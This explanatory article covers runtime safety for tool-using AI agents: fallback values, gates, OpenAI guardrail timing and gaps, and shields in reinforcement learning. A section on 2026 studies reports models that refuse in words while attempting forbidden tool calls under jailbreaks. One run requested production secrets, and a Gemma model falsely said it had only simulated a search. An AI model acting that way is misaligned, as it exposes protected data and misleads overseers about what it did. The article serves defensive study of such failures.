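# Safe fallback values and runtime shields for agents whose actions have side effects

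## Where an agent can be stopped, and when its effects become real

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in a loop, observing the result of each before it chooses the next. Safe fallback values and runtime shields are two ways to limit the harm an agent can do while it runs, without retraining it. A fallback value is a fixed output, known to be acceptable, that software releases in place of one it has rejected. For example, a stock refusal might replace something dangerous the agent had written. A shield is a component that restricts or corrects actions before they execute, based on a safety rule and a model of the agent's surroundings. The idea of a shield comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that systems meet their specifications. Researchers later adapted it to reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions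 earn reward.

Fallback values and runtime shields both replace something harmful with something harmless, but at different times. A fallback value often replaces the agent's answer only after the agent has finished, just before the answer is sent. That is early enough for a chatbot, but may be too late for an agent that has already moved money.

### How an agent runs

In an agent built on a language model, an application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, which are operations the application can carry out. The model replies with either text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as an order number and an amount to refund. The application executes the request and sends back the output along with the conversation so far, and the model replies again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls, and that reply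 is the final answer.

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The code around the model, commonly called the harness, does that. *SkVM* (2026), a paper on running the same agent skills across different models, places the harness between the model and everything the agent can interact with.

Most defences rely on the period between the model's request for a tool call and its execution, when the call is still just data that the harness can inspect, change or drop. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the application sees them. Developers can choose not to enable such a tool, but they cannot stop a call that the application learns about only after it has run.

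When a system only returns text, its operator has just that text to check and must do so before somebody reads it. Tools add side effects, which are changes outside the agent's own memory that persist after the tool call. A call might delete a file, take money out of an account, or change only what another person knows. The last of these is easy to overlook because restoring a file or a database does not undo it.

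*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its context and the world outside. The context, meaning the conversation and whatever the agent has gathered so far, is data, so the harness can always cut it back to an earlier point. The world outside can be rolled back only in part. If a harness rewinds the context to a point before a refund but the refund itself stands, the agent has no record of having paid it and may well pay it again.

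### One refund in four steps

For example, a customer might tell an online shop's support assistant that a lamp arrived broken. The assistant looks up the order, refunds 50 dollars, emails the customer a confirmation, and then writes its final answer in the chat window. This is realistic, since OpenAI's guide *Function calling* lists issuing refunds among the things a developer might let a model do.

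The key moment in each step is its commit point, after which the effect exists outside the system that could have withheld it. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines commit in nearly the same way, as the time when a side effect becomes durable or externally visible and the software running the agent can no longer roll it back automatically.

| Step | What changes outside the agent | Commit point |
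|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | Nothing | None |
| Refund 50 dollars | The shop's money is on its way to the customer | The payment company accepts the request |
| Email the customer | The customer can read the message and act on it | The shop's mail system sends the message |
| Write the final answer | The customer reads the text in the chat | The application displays the text |

The lookup is mostly harmless, but it puts the customer's address and order history into the agent's context. The agent could then include them in the email two steps later, so a check on the lookup serves to limit what might leak there.

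The table simplifies refunds, because the same tool call can leave days to cancel or no time at all, depending on how the customer paid. Stripe, a payment company, submits refund requests to the customer's bank or card issuer, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. Software can cancel a refund only while its status is "requires_action", which Stripe's *Cancel a refund* limits to payment methods that require the customer to act first. When Stripe handles the refund by email, the deadline for canceling is when the customer submits their bank details, according to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*.

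One side effect can also trigger others. Stripe emails the customer about a refund if the shop has turned that setting on and the customer's record includes an email address. The customer may therefore learn of the refund even if someone blocks the assistant's own email in step three.

For the email, the commit point is dispatch, whether or not the customer has opened the message. Developers can delay the commit point. For example, if the mail system holds every outgoing message for ten minutes, the shop can still withhold the email during that time.

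The final answer also belongs on the timeline, since Chen and colleagues count output to the user as an effect. Some applications stream the answer, displaying each piece as the model produces it. Each piece commits when it is displayed, so by the time a checker can judge the whole text, the user has read most of it.

### Four places to intervene

The earliest intervention restricts the agent's options before it chooses. OpenAI lets a developer limit the model to a subset of its tools for a given request, so the shop could withhold the refund tool until the lookup has returned an order that qualifies. A developer can also restrict which arguments the model supplies to a tool. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, and gives the example of a refund function with no parameters, where the application's code supplies the order number.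 OpenAI offers this as advice on reliability, but it also improves safety, because an agent that never supplies an order number cannot pick the wrong one. Restrictions at this stage can prevent any effect, since the agent has not yet acted. However, the developer has to decide without seeing what the agent would have done, and a shop that removes the refund tool blocks correct refunds as well as mistaken ones.

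A gate checks each tool call an agent proposes and, before the call runs, allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the same three outcomes. If the assistant proposes to refund 500 dollars on a 50-dollar lamp, the gate can refuse the call or change the amount to 50. In the design that *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes, a refused call never runs, and the agent receives a rejection message instead of the tool's result and can then plan again. A block therefore usually results in a no-op, the action of doing nothing.

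A gate can change the current call and later ones, but not calls that have already committed, so the order of calls matters. OpenAI notes that a model may issue several calls in a single turn, and our assistant could well propose the refund and the confirmation email together. If the gate blocks the refund but passes the email, the customer receives confirmation of a refund that was not issued. OpenAI's interface allows the model to be limited to at most one call per turn, which gives the agent a chance to see the rejection before it writes the email.

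After a call has run, the remaining option is to reverse its effect. Whether this works depends much more on the effect than on the agent. Zhai and colleagues write, "A better planner cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered." The shop can delete its own copy of the email and ask for the 50 dollars back.

Post-hoc replacement, the last point of intervention, replaces an agent's output after the agent has produced it and any tool calls have run. It gives firm control over the text that the application releases, but it cannot undo the refund or the email, which have already committed. It can also make things worse by misleading the customer. Suppose a checker rejects the wording of the answer and releases a stock line saying that the assistant cannot help with this request. The customer has just received 50 dollars and an email about it, but now reads a message suggesting that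 nothing was done.

Chen and colleagues sort existing defences in much the same way, by when they act, and add confinement during execution, which means running the agent's commands in an isolated environment so that mistakes stay inside it. They also point out that an early check can prevent damage but has little evidence to use, and that waiting until the agent has acted provides more evidence but may make prevention impossible.

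### Which effects can come back

An effect is reversible if some further action restores the exact prior state. For example, creating a file can be reversed by deleting it. An effect is compensable if no action restores the prior state but a new one can offset the damage acceptably, as when a traveller cancels a booked ticket and pays a fee. An effect is irreversible if nothing can offset it, or if doing so would take prohibitive effort or money. Deleting the only copy of a photograph is irreversible. Zhai and colleagues use these three classes and a separate one for actions that change nothing, such as the order lookup.

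Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls the same email irreversible because the software running the agent cannot restore the prior state alone. Zhai and colleagues' test requires only a tolerable outcome, which a correction can achieve without restoring the prior state. The stricter test seems the better guide for a message that discloses something. Waghmare and Sufi observe in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) that readers of a public message may still know its content after the sender has deleted it.

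The 50-dollar refund does not fit neatly into one class. It is itself a compensating action, since it offsets the original charge without erasing it. If the refund was a mistake, the shop needs a second compensating action, which generally depends on the customer agreeing to pay again.

### Rules, shields and the word "post"

Gates and shields are best at enforcing safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". In Ray's version of the definition, a set P of acceptable infinite sequences of actions is a safety property if every infinite sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Every violation therefore shows at a definite step. "Refunds on one order never exceed the price paid" is a safety property because it is broken by the refund that takes the total over the limit, and a gate that keeps a running total can refuse that refund.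 "Every refund is eventually followed by an email" is not a safety property because the email might still come however long the customer has waited, so there is no step at which a gate could detect a violation.

For rules of the first kind, the no-op is a convenient default. In Ray's model, a blocked call has no external effect, so if no rule has been broken so far, blocking cannot break one. Ray states that the model excludes the indirect effects of blocking, such as delays or retries by the agent.

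Some machines keep moving when the agent does nothing, as a car at speed does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The check therefore has to look ahead, which a shield does and a simple gate does not. A shield uses a model of the environment to reject actions that break no rule now but lead to a position where a breach may become unavoidable. Because braking takes many steps, the car also needs a fallback policy rather than a single safe output. A fallback policy is a rule for acting safely over many steps after a check has rejected the agent's choice.

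Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses but before the environment executes anything, and substitutes a safe action if the chosen one is unsafe. The term is easy to confuse with post-hoc replacement. On the refund timeline, a post-posed shield would act at the gate, while the 50 dollars are still in the shop's account, whereas post-hoc replacement happens after the money and the email have gone. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) uses "post-shield" in another sense, for a shield that engineers apply after training has ended rather than while the agent learns. That shield also corrects an action before it takes effect.

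## Replacing an assistant's answer after its tools have run

Replacing an answer after the tools have run is too late to stop a refund, but it provides a guarantee that holds for any agent and can be proved in two lines.

Let A be an agent that turns a request x into an answer A(x). Let C be a check that accepts or rejects answers, and let y0 be a fallback value such as a stock refusal. A wrapper W runs the agent, applies the check and releases

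W(x) = A(x) if C accepts A(x), and W(x) = y0 otherwise.

Assume that C accepts y0. Then C accepts every answer that W releases:

- If C accepts A(x), then W releases A(x), which C has just accepted.
- If C rejects A(x), then W releases y0, which C accepts by assumption.

The proof assumes nothing about A, which could be a language model, a careless script or a program that an attacker wrote. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same construction, with a "judge" as the check and a "dummy output" as the fallback. The judge takes the request as well as the answer as input, so the fallback has to be acceptable for every request. This is difficult because "I can't help with that" is a fine reply to someone who wants malware but a bad one to someone who has swallowed too many pills.

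The proof also assumes that A finishes. A language model stops writing when it produces an end marker. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so the software around it caps the number of steps. Melo and colleagues point out that an agent loop can still continue forever, even if each step in it ends. C would then never receive an answer to check. A time limit fixes this. If A and C have not both finished within T seconds, W releases y0, so the user always gets an answer that passes C.

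The guarantee is only as good as C, because the theorem still holds when C misses a harmful answer and W releases it. It also holds for a useless wrapper that rejects everything and returns y0 to every customer. Melo and colleagues accept that the fallback may make the system less accurate, and they regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty.

### Why the wrapper need not examine the agent

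The more ambitious approach would be to prove in advance that A never gives a bad answer, but no method can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from computability theory, states that no program can decide, for all programs, whether the function each one computes has a given property, unless all of those functions have it or none do.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that works on a puzzle and opens a safe if it finds a solution. The program obeys the rule "never open the safe" exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The puzzle can be whether another program ever stops, which Turing proved no general procedure can decide. A checker that cleared every safe program and no unsafe one would have to confirm every case in which the other program never stops, and no procedure can do that either.

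One of Pérez-Acle's example programs searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but certifying it as safe would require proving Goldbach's conjecture, which is still an open problem. Running a program can therefore expose a violation, but a clean run so far does not prove that the program is safe.

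Real computers are finite, so exhaustive checking is possible in principle, but it would take far too long. Melo and colleagues note that a neural network with a fixed input of L bits has 2^L inputs to test. At 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of plain text, that is already about 2 × 10^90 inputs. Rules that cover only a program's first T steps are decidable, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly T steps on some programs.

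None of this shows that a particular shop's assistant can't be verified. Melo and colleagues argue for building systems from components that already have proofs, and Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest that the obstacle to verification comes more from adversarial programs than from typical ones. The wrapper doesn't require verifying the assistant, because C checks one finished answer at a time. Checking that one answer contains no card number is much easier than proving that the assistant will never give an answer that contains one.

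### Where the proof stops

When an agent with tools runs, it produces an answer y and a set of effects E. The wrapper releases either y or the fallback answer y0, and E is the same in both cases.

If C reads the log of tool calls and judges the whole pair, the proof needs the stronger assumption that C accepts (y0, E) for every E the agent might cause. This assumption fails when E contains something unacceptable, such as a 500-dollar refund on a 50-dollar lamp. C can correctly reject the run, but W has no acceptable pair to release in its place.

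The time limit has the same gap. Releasing the stock line y0 after T seconds answers the customer but does not stop the agent, and a refund request already on its way to the payment company may still go through afterward. If the harness also shuts the agent down at T seconds, the run might end after the refund but before the confirmation email is sent.

Suppose the refund assistant pays out those 500 dollars and then truthfully reports the payment. C rejects the answer and W releases the stock refusal, consistent with the theorem. The shop is still 450 dollars short, and the wrapper has removed an accurate account of the payment.

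A fallback value written for a chatbot is therefore often false when an agent uses it. The shop could use a message that is true whatever the agent has done, such as "We can't show this reply. Changes to your order may already have gone through, and a member of staff will check them." It could also send staff the list of executed calls whenever C rejects an answer. Neither measure returns the money, but someone would know to ask for it back.

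The same wrapper works much better around each tool call than around the final answer. Melo and colleagues allow the "output" to be a command that an agent sends to its actuators, the parts that act on its surroundings. If C judges each command before it runs, and the fallback y0 is a no-op, the wrapper blocks the commands that C rejects, and the proof covers what the agent does as well as what it writes.

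### When OpenAI's guardrails run

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library for building agents, has checks in several of these positions, and OpenAI calls them all guardrails. If a guardrail triggers a "tripwire", the SDK raises an error and halts the run. The fallback value is then whatever the developer's code shows the customer after catching the error. The timings below come from *Guardrails*, part of the SDK's documentation.

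| Guardrail | When it runs | What a rejection can stop | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, blocking | Before the model starts | The whole run | Nothing, as no tool has run |
| Input, parallel (the default) | Alongside the model and its tools | The rest of the run | Calls that have already run |
| Tool input | Before a function tool executes | That call | Earlier calls |
| Tool output | After a function tool executes | The agent's view of the result | The call's effect |
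| Output | After the final answer | Release of the answer | Every call in the run |

By default, the SDK starts an input guardrail and the agent together to save time. OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. If the guardrail takes two seconds to recognise a fraudulent request and the assistant needs one second to issue the refund, the SDK cancels the run after the refund has been issued. Setting "runInParallel" to false makes the model wait for the guardrail to finish. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky.

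When a workflow passes a request through several agents, OpenAI's input guardrails run only for the first agent, and its output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. If a reception agent hands the customer to a refund agent, which then hands over to a third agent that writes the reply, neither kind of guardrail runs on the refund agent. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

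Tool guardrails do this, but only for function tools, which developers define with the SDK's "tool()" function. They do not cover the tools that OpenAI hosts, or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches to files. OpenAI says they also do not apply to handoffs between agents, and that an agent used as a tool by another agent does not directly expose the guardrail options. These gaps matter because a shell can do almost anything. A shop that guards its refund function could still be exposed if the same assistant has a shell with access to the payment credentials.

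A guardrail on a function tool can return "rejectContent", which gives the agent a message in place of the tool's result. The SDK skips the call if the guardrail runs before the tool. If the guardrail runs afterwards, the tool has already executed and the SDK replaces only the result. OpenAI's example replaces any result containing "sk-", a string that marks a secret key, with the message "Output contained sensitive data."

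Replacing a tool's result is useful for the order lookup, since it can keep a customer's private details out of the agent's context. For the refund, it could be harmful. If the payment tool sends 50 dollars and returns a receipt that trips the guardrail, the agent receives a rejection message instead of the receipt. It might reasonably conclude that the refund failed and try again. The replacement message should therefore state that the call went through.

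The SDK also lets a developer mark a tool as needing human approval. When the agent calls that tool, the SDK records an interruption instead of executing the call and returns a saved state. The application resumes from that state once someone has approved or rejected the call. The customer may have to wait, but the money stays in the shop's account until that decision.

### Refusing in words while calling the tool

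Several experiments from 2026 show that developers cannot safely assume an agent's final answer reveals even roughly what happened. For example, a polite refusal does not guarantee that the agent did not use its tools.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and asked for data the models were not supposed to touch. Most requests used jailbreaks, meaning wording designed to get around a model's safety training. Each request ran under three system prompts: one neutral, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. Including some harmless controls, there were 17,420 usable runs.

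Under the prompt that encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79.3%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same prompt was 7.2%. The safety prompt lowered the rates to between 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, but the six models still produced 219 runs with both a refusal and an attempted forbidden call.

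In one run under the tool-encouraging prompt, Claude recognised the jailbreak in its reasoning and decided not to go along with it. It then chose to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and requested four production secrets, including a database password. Software blocked the requests, but the same decision would have exposed the secrets in a system without such controls.

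The 79.3% figure probably overstates how often a model refuses after a forbidden call has succeeded. It combines ordinary runs with runs in which software denied forbidden calls, and a model that has just been denied access has good reason to end by saying it cannot help. Denials do not explain all the refusals, though, since Cartagena and Teixeira also classified failures from runs without blocking and found 511 refusals alongside forbidden calls.

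Another innocent explanation is that a model looked at the data, saw that it was sensitive and declined to share it. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that this is hard to reconcile with the fact that 167 of the 219 cases involved a single forbidden call. That argument against exploration seems weak to me, because a model that looked once and then refused would also make a single forbidden call.

 For a wrapper the motive matters little anyway, because the query has reached the data source by the time the refusal appears.

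Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same pattern without jailbreaks. They gave seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters each, 296 harmful requests. Each request came with the address of a relevant web page and a tool that could fetch it. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their tool calls, ranging from none for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo. The result may not carry over to payments, because the models were small and the tool could only read a page. The refusal was also not necessarily the model's final answer, since the model wrote another response after reading the page.

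In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law to compare chat with tool use. The prompts came in matched sets of three: a plain chat request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure or jailbreak-style framing. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When given tools, the models made an unsafe call for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests they refused in chat, depending on the model. With the added pressure or framing, the figure for Qwen3-14B reached 66%.

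The 66% figure pairs a refusal from one run with a tool call from another, so it does not show that the model refused and made the call in the same run. The wording also differed between runs, since the tool prompts explicitly invoked particular tools. Gupta and colleagues recorded the calls without executing them. Their transcripts do include two cases in which Gemma-3-27B refused and made a call in the same run. In one, the model wrote that it had only simulated a search for privileged legal files and would not carry it out, but the log for the same turn contained the real call.

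A low rate can also be misleading. Command R 7B had the smallest gap under ordinary tool prompts, at 10%, but this was due more to avoiding tools than to choosing them well. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of being shown tools from the effect of being told to use them. They gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public test set for agents. Describing the model as an agent made little consistent difference. Showing the model the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even with an instruction to reply in ordinary text. Telling the model to execute the request lowered refusals further, for a total drop of 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points from plain chat. Llama-3.1-8B went from refusing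 94% of requests to refusing about 10%.

Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to judge refusals in chat but looked for particular function calls when tools were available, so part of the drop could come from the change of measure. Like Gupta and colleagues, they compared separate runs, so their result is good evidence that agents shouldn't be tested only in chat, but weaker evidence of how often an agent contradicts itself within a single run.

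Runs that contain both a refusal and a forbidden call are the worst case for post-hoc replacement. C reads the polite refusal and releases it, since this is very likely the kind of text it was built to accept. Improving how C evaluates text would not help, because the refusal is acceptable as text.

### When replacing the answer is enough

Replacing the answer is enough when the agent's tools change nothing outside the agent and any harm would come from someone reading the answer. Releasing the answer is then the only commit point that matters, and the wrapper acts before it. An assistant that searches a company's manuals and explains them to staff usually meets both conditions.

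However, read-only tools can still cause harm. Looking up a patient's record without permission can be a breach even if the agent never repeats what it found. A tool that fetches web pages can also send information out, because the agent may include a customer's details in the address it requests, and replacing the answer afterwards does not undo that request.

For harms in the text itself, such as instructions for making a weapon, checking the answer can work better than controlling the tools. In an experiment by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B fetched the web page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, yet 67.2% of its responses were harmful. It mostly answered from what it had learned in training. A gate on the fetching tool would therefore have missed most of the harmful responses, while a check on the final answer would have had a chance to reject all of them.

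Leaks of private data are similar if the data came from a lookup the agent was allowed to make. Cartagena and Teixeira planted recognisable personal details in their mock tools' results. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call and repeated such details in its answer in 46% of runs with harmful requests. In another 21%, it attempted a forbidden call but refused the request in its answer. An output check that recognised the planted details could have withheld the leaking answers, but it would have found nothing to withhold in the refusals.

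## A shield for a water-tank controller in reinforcement learning

Doing nothing is usually a safe substitute for a rejected refund, but it can let a filling water tank overflow. Sometimes the tank reaches a state where every available action can lead to an overflow, so the shield has to intervene before then.

### Learning to heat water cheaply

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is its rule for picking actions, to increase the total reward. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probability of each possible next state.

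A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, since it can't learn much about actions it never takes. This makes training risky. An agent that learns from a penalty for overflowing a tank has to overflow it first.

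Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a 100-litre hot water tank. The heater's energy use depends on how full the tank is, but the exact relationship is unknown, so the agent has to learn which levels use less energy. It controls only the inflow valve, which lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open. Between 0 and 1 litres a second flow out, whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

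### Building the shield

Alshiekh and colleagues write these rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every second from now on" and X means "one second later". The rule for opening the valve is

G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

If the valve is closed now and open a second later, it must stay open for the two seconds after that. A matching rule applies to closing, and two more rules require the water level to stay above 0 and below 100.

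A standard algorithm turns the formulas into a safety automaton, a simple machine that reads the valve setting and the water level every second and enters an error state as soon as something breaks a rule. It needs to store only the valve's current setting and how long the valve has been in that setting. It treats levels from 1 to 99 litres as acceptable and has two separate bands for unacceptable levels, one below 1 litre and one above 99 litres.

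The shield also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of what the tank can do. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres a second. With the valve closed, it stays the same or falls by up to 1 litre a second. The abstraction contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater, which is irrelevant to the safety rules. It must include everything the real tank can do, though it may also include behaviour the tank never shows.

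Pairing the states of the automaton with those of the abstraction produces a two-player game. The environment chooses how the water level changes, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller chooses the valve setting. The controller loses if the game reaches the error state. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all the rule-breaking states into one state and all the states where the tank has departed from its abstraction into another, which leaves 602 states. That total fits 100 water levels for each of six valve conditions (open or closed, with zero, one or two seconds left to hold), plus the two merged states.

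The next step is to find the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. The usual algorithm starts with all states that don't violate a rule. It then removes any state where every available action could lead to a violation or an already removed state, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove.

Suppose the level is 98 and the valve has to stay open for one more second. The level may reach 100, so the first pass removes this state. The second pass removes a level of 96 with two seconds left to hold, because one second later the level may be 98 with one second left.

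The shield then permits exactly those actions that keep the game in W. Let g be the current state of the game, l the latest observation of the tank, a the agent's proposed action and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows. A post-posed shield outputs

λ(g, l, a) = a if δ(g, l, a) ∈ W, and λ(g, l, a) = a′ otherwise,

where a′ is an arbitrary but fixed action with δ(g, l, a′) ∈ W.

This shield has the same form as the wrapper around an assistant's answer, with a′ in place of the stock refusal. The proof for the wrapper relied on the assumption that the fallback was acceptable for every request. Here, every state in W has an acceptable fallback because, by definition, at least one action leads back into W. If the tank starts in W and the shield executes only such actions, the tank never leaves W, so it never breaks a rule and the shield always has a replacement available.

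A single fallback value would not work here, because keeping the valve closed may eventually empty the tank and keeping it open may eventually flood it. The replacement action therefore has to depend on the state.

### Why the valve must stay closed above 93 litres

A simpler check might reject only actions that could break a rule within the next second. The table gives the highest level the tank could reach if the agent opens the valve and then obeys the three-second rule.

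| Level when the valve opens | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 litres | 99 | 101 | 103 |
| 94 litres | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| 93 litres | 95 | 97 | 99 |

Opening the valve at 97 litres passes the one-second check, because the level reaches at most 99. If it reaches 99, there is no safe action left to substitute, even though no rule has been broken yet. Keeping the valve open may overflow the tank, and closing it breaks the three-second rule.

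The shield prevents this by blocking the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds before the controller can close it to stop the level rising. The level can rise by 2 litres per second in that time, or 6 litres in total, and it must not exceed 99. Similarly, the tank can lose 3 litres while the valve has to stay closed, and at least 1 litre must remain, so the controller can close the valve only at 4 litres or more.

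Opening the valve at 94 litres might well be harmless, for instance if water flows in and out at 1 litre a second. The shield forbids it anyway, because the abstraction can't rule out the worst case. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that no shield with this information can safely allow more actions. For every action the shield forbids, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which the action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

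### Before or after the agent chooses

Preemptive and post-posed shields use the same winning region. At 95 litres with the valve closed, a preemptive shield lists "closed" as the only safe action. The agent chooses only from this list, so the unsafe actions are not part of its environment.

Now suppose that an agent with a post-posed shield proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The environment returns a reward for keeping the valve closed, and the agent updates its estimate for that action. It's less obvious what the agent should learn about the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two options:

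- The agent gives the rejected action a penalty. It can then learn that opening at 95 litres is a bad idea without ever overflowing the tank, although nothing guarantees that it will learn this for every unsafe action.
- The agent gives the rejected action the same reward as its replacement. "Open" then looks exactly as good as "closed" at 95 litres, because both have the same result while the shield is there.

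The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. If the agent ranks three actions and all are unsafe, the shield substitutes a safe action. The agent can then make four updates from that single step, one for each rejected action and one for the replacement.

An engineer can add a post-posed shield to an agent that has already finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

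Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find an optimal policy in any MDP. The environment and the shield together form another MDP, so these proofs carry over to shielded learning under certain conditions. In general, the agent must observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. For the tank, this includes how long the valve has held its setting. Otherwise, the agent couldn't tell why proposing "close" at 50 litres sometimes closes the valve and sometimes doesn't. With a post-posed shield, the probability of each replacement when the agent has proposed nothing safe must also stay the same throughout training. The fixed a′ in the rule above satisfies this.

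### The first experiments

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated environments. The results are mostly learning curves from small problems, but they show that a shield need not slow learning.

In the first experiment, a robot had to visit coloured regions of a grid in a fixed order. On a 9-by-9 grid, it had to avoid walls and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. On a 15-by-9 grid, it had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the smaller grid and 0.6 seconds for the larger one. Only the unshielded agents received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. On the larger grid, only one agent found the best path. It submitted rankings of three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones.

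In the second experiment, a car learned to drive clockwise around a block. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. The shield received only information about which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car used a neural network that took its position and heading as input.

The third was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers. The shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers aboard. The agent with the shield never broke either rule and scored about as well as the agent without it.

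A post-posed shield for the water tank took less than a second to compute. Agents trained with Q-learning or SARSA, a related method, reached an optimal policy with or without the shield. The shielded agents reached it much sooner, presumably because they spend no time on actions that lead to a flood.

### Why the shield has to stay on

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested whether engineers could remove a shield once the agent had learned to behave safely. They used a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its opponent. The shield estimated the risk of a collision for each corridor at the next crossing and blocked the risky ones.

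They trained one agent without a shield and three with a shield. Two of the shielded agents received a penalty of 100 points for each action the shield blocked. Each agent then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. The table gives the results for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to take risks and cut off its opponent.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
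| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, 1% risk limit, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, 50% risk limit, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With a shield in place, all four agents did about equally well, and none lost through a collision. Without it, all three agents that had trained with a shield did worse and had more collisions than the agent that had trained without one.

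The agent without penalties never experienced a collision in training, so it had no reason to avoid one. Penalties helped somewhat but didn't close the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the shield blocks an action several moves before the crash it might cause, which makes it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

Training an agent with a shield does not make it safe to run without one. A team that removes the shield after training to save computing time could end up with a more dangerous agent than if it had never used one.

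### Masking, replacement and projection

The tank's valve has only two settings, but many controllers choose from a continuous range, such as a steering angle. A shield for such a controller can turn an unsafe action into a safe one in several ways, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides into three groups. Suppose a boat's rudder can turn from −10 to 10 degrees, only angles from −4 to 4 are currently safe, and the agent proposes 7.

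- **Replacement** discards the 7 and uses another safe angle, either a random one or one from a trusted backup controller.
- **Projection** uses the safe angle closest to the proposal, which is 4.
- **Masking** lets the agent choose only from the safe range. In the version that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions, the full range shrinks to fit the safe one, so an output of 7 becomes 2.8.

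Masking is a preemptive method, and the other two are post-posed.

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising a drone that moves in two dimensions. They used five learning algorithms and repeated each configuration with ten random seeds. All three methods prevented every safety violation, while the unshielded agents still committed some after their learning had levelled off. The methods differed more clearly on the drone task, where replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least.

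Projection did worse partly because it moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range. This often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step, and a few bad proposals in a row can leave very few. Small rounding errors also sometimes prevented the software from finding a solution, so projection needed its own backup. The mixed results for continuous masking are harder to interpret and may not apply to masking in general, because the continuous version works only when the safe range has the same centre as the full range, as in the rudder example. Krasowski and colleagues found that masking is easy to implement and performs well when the agent chooses from a short list of actions.

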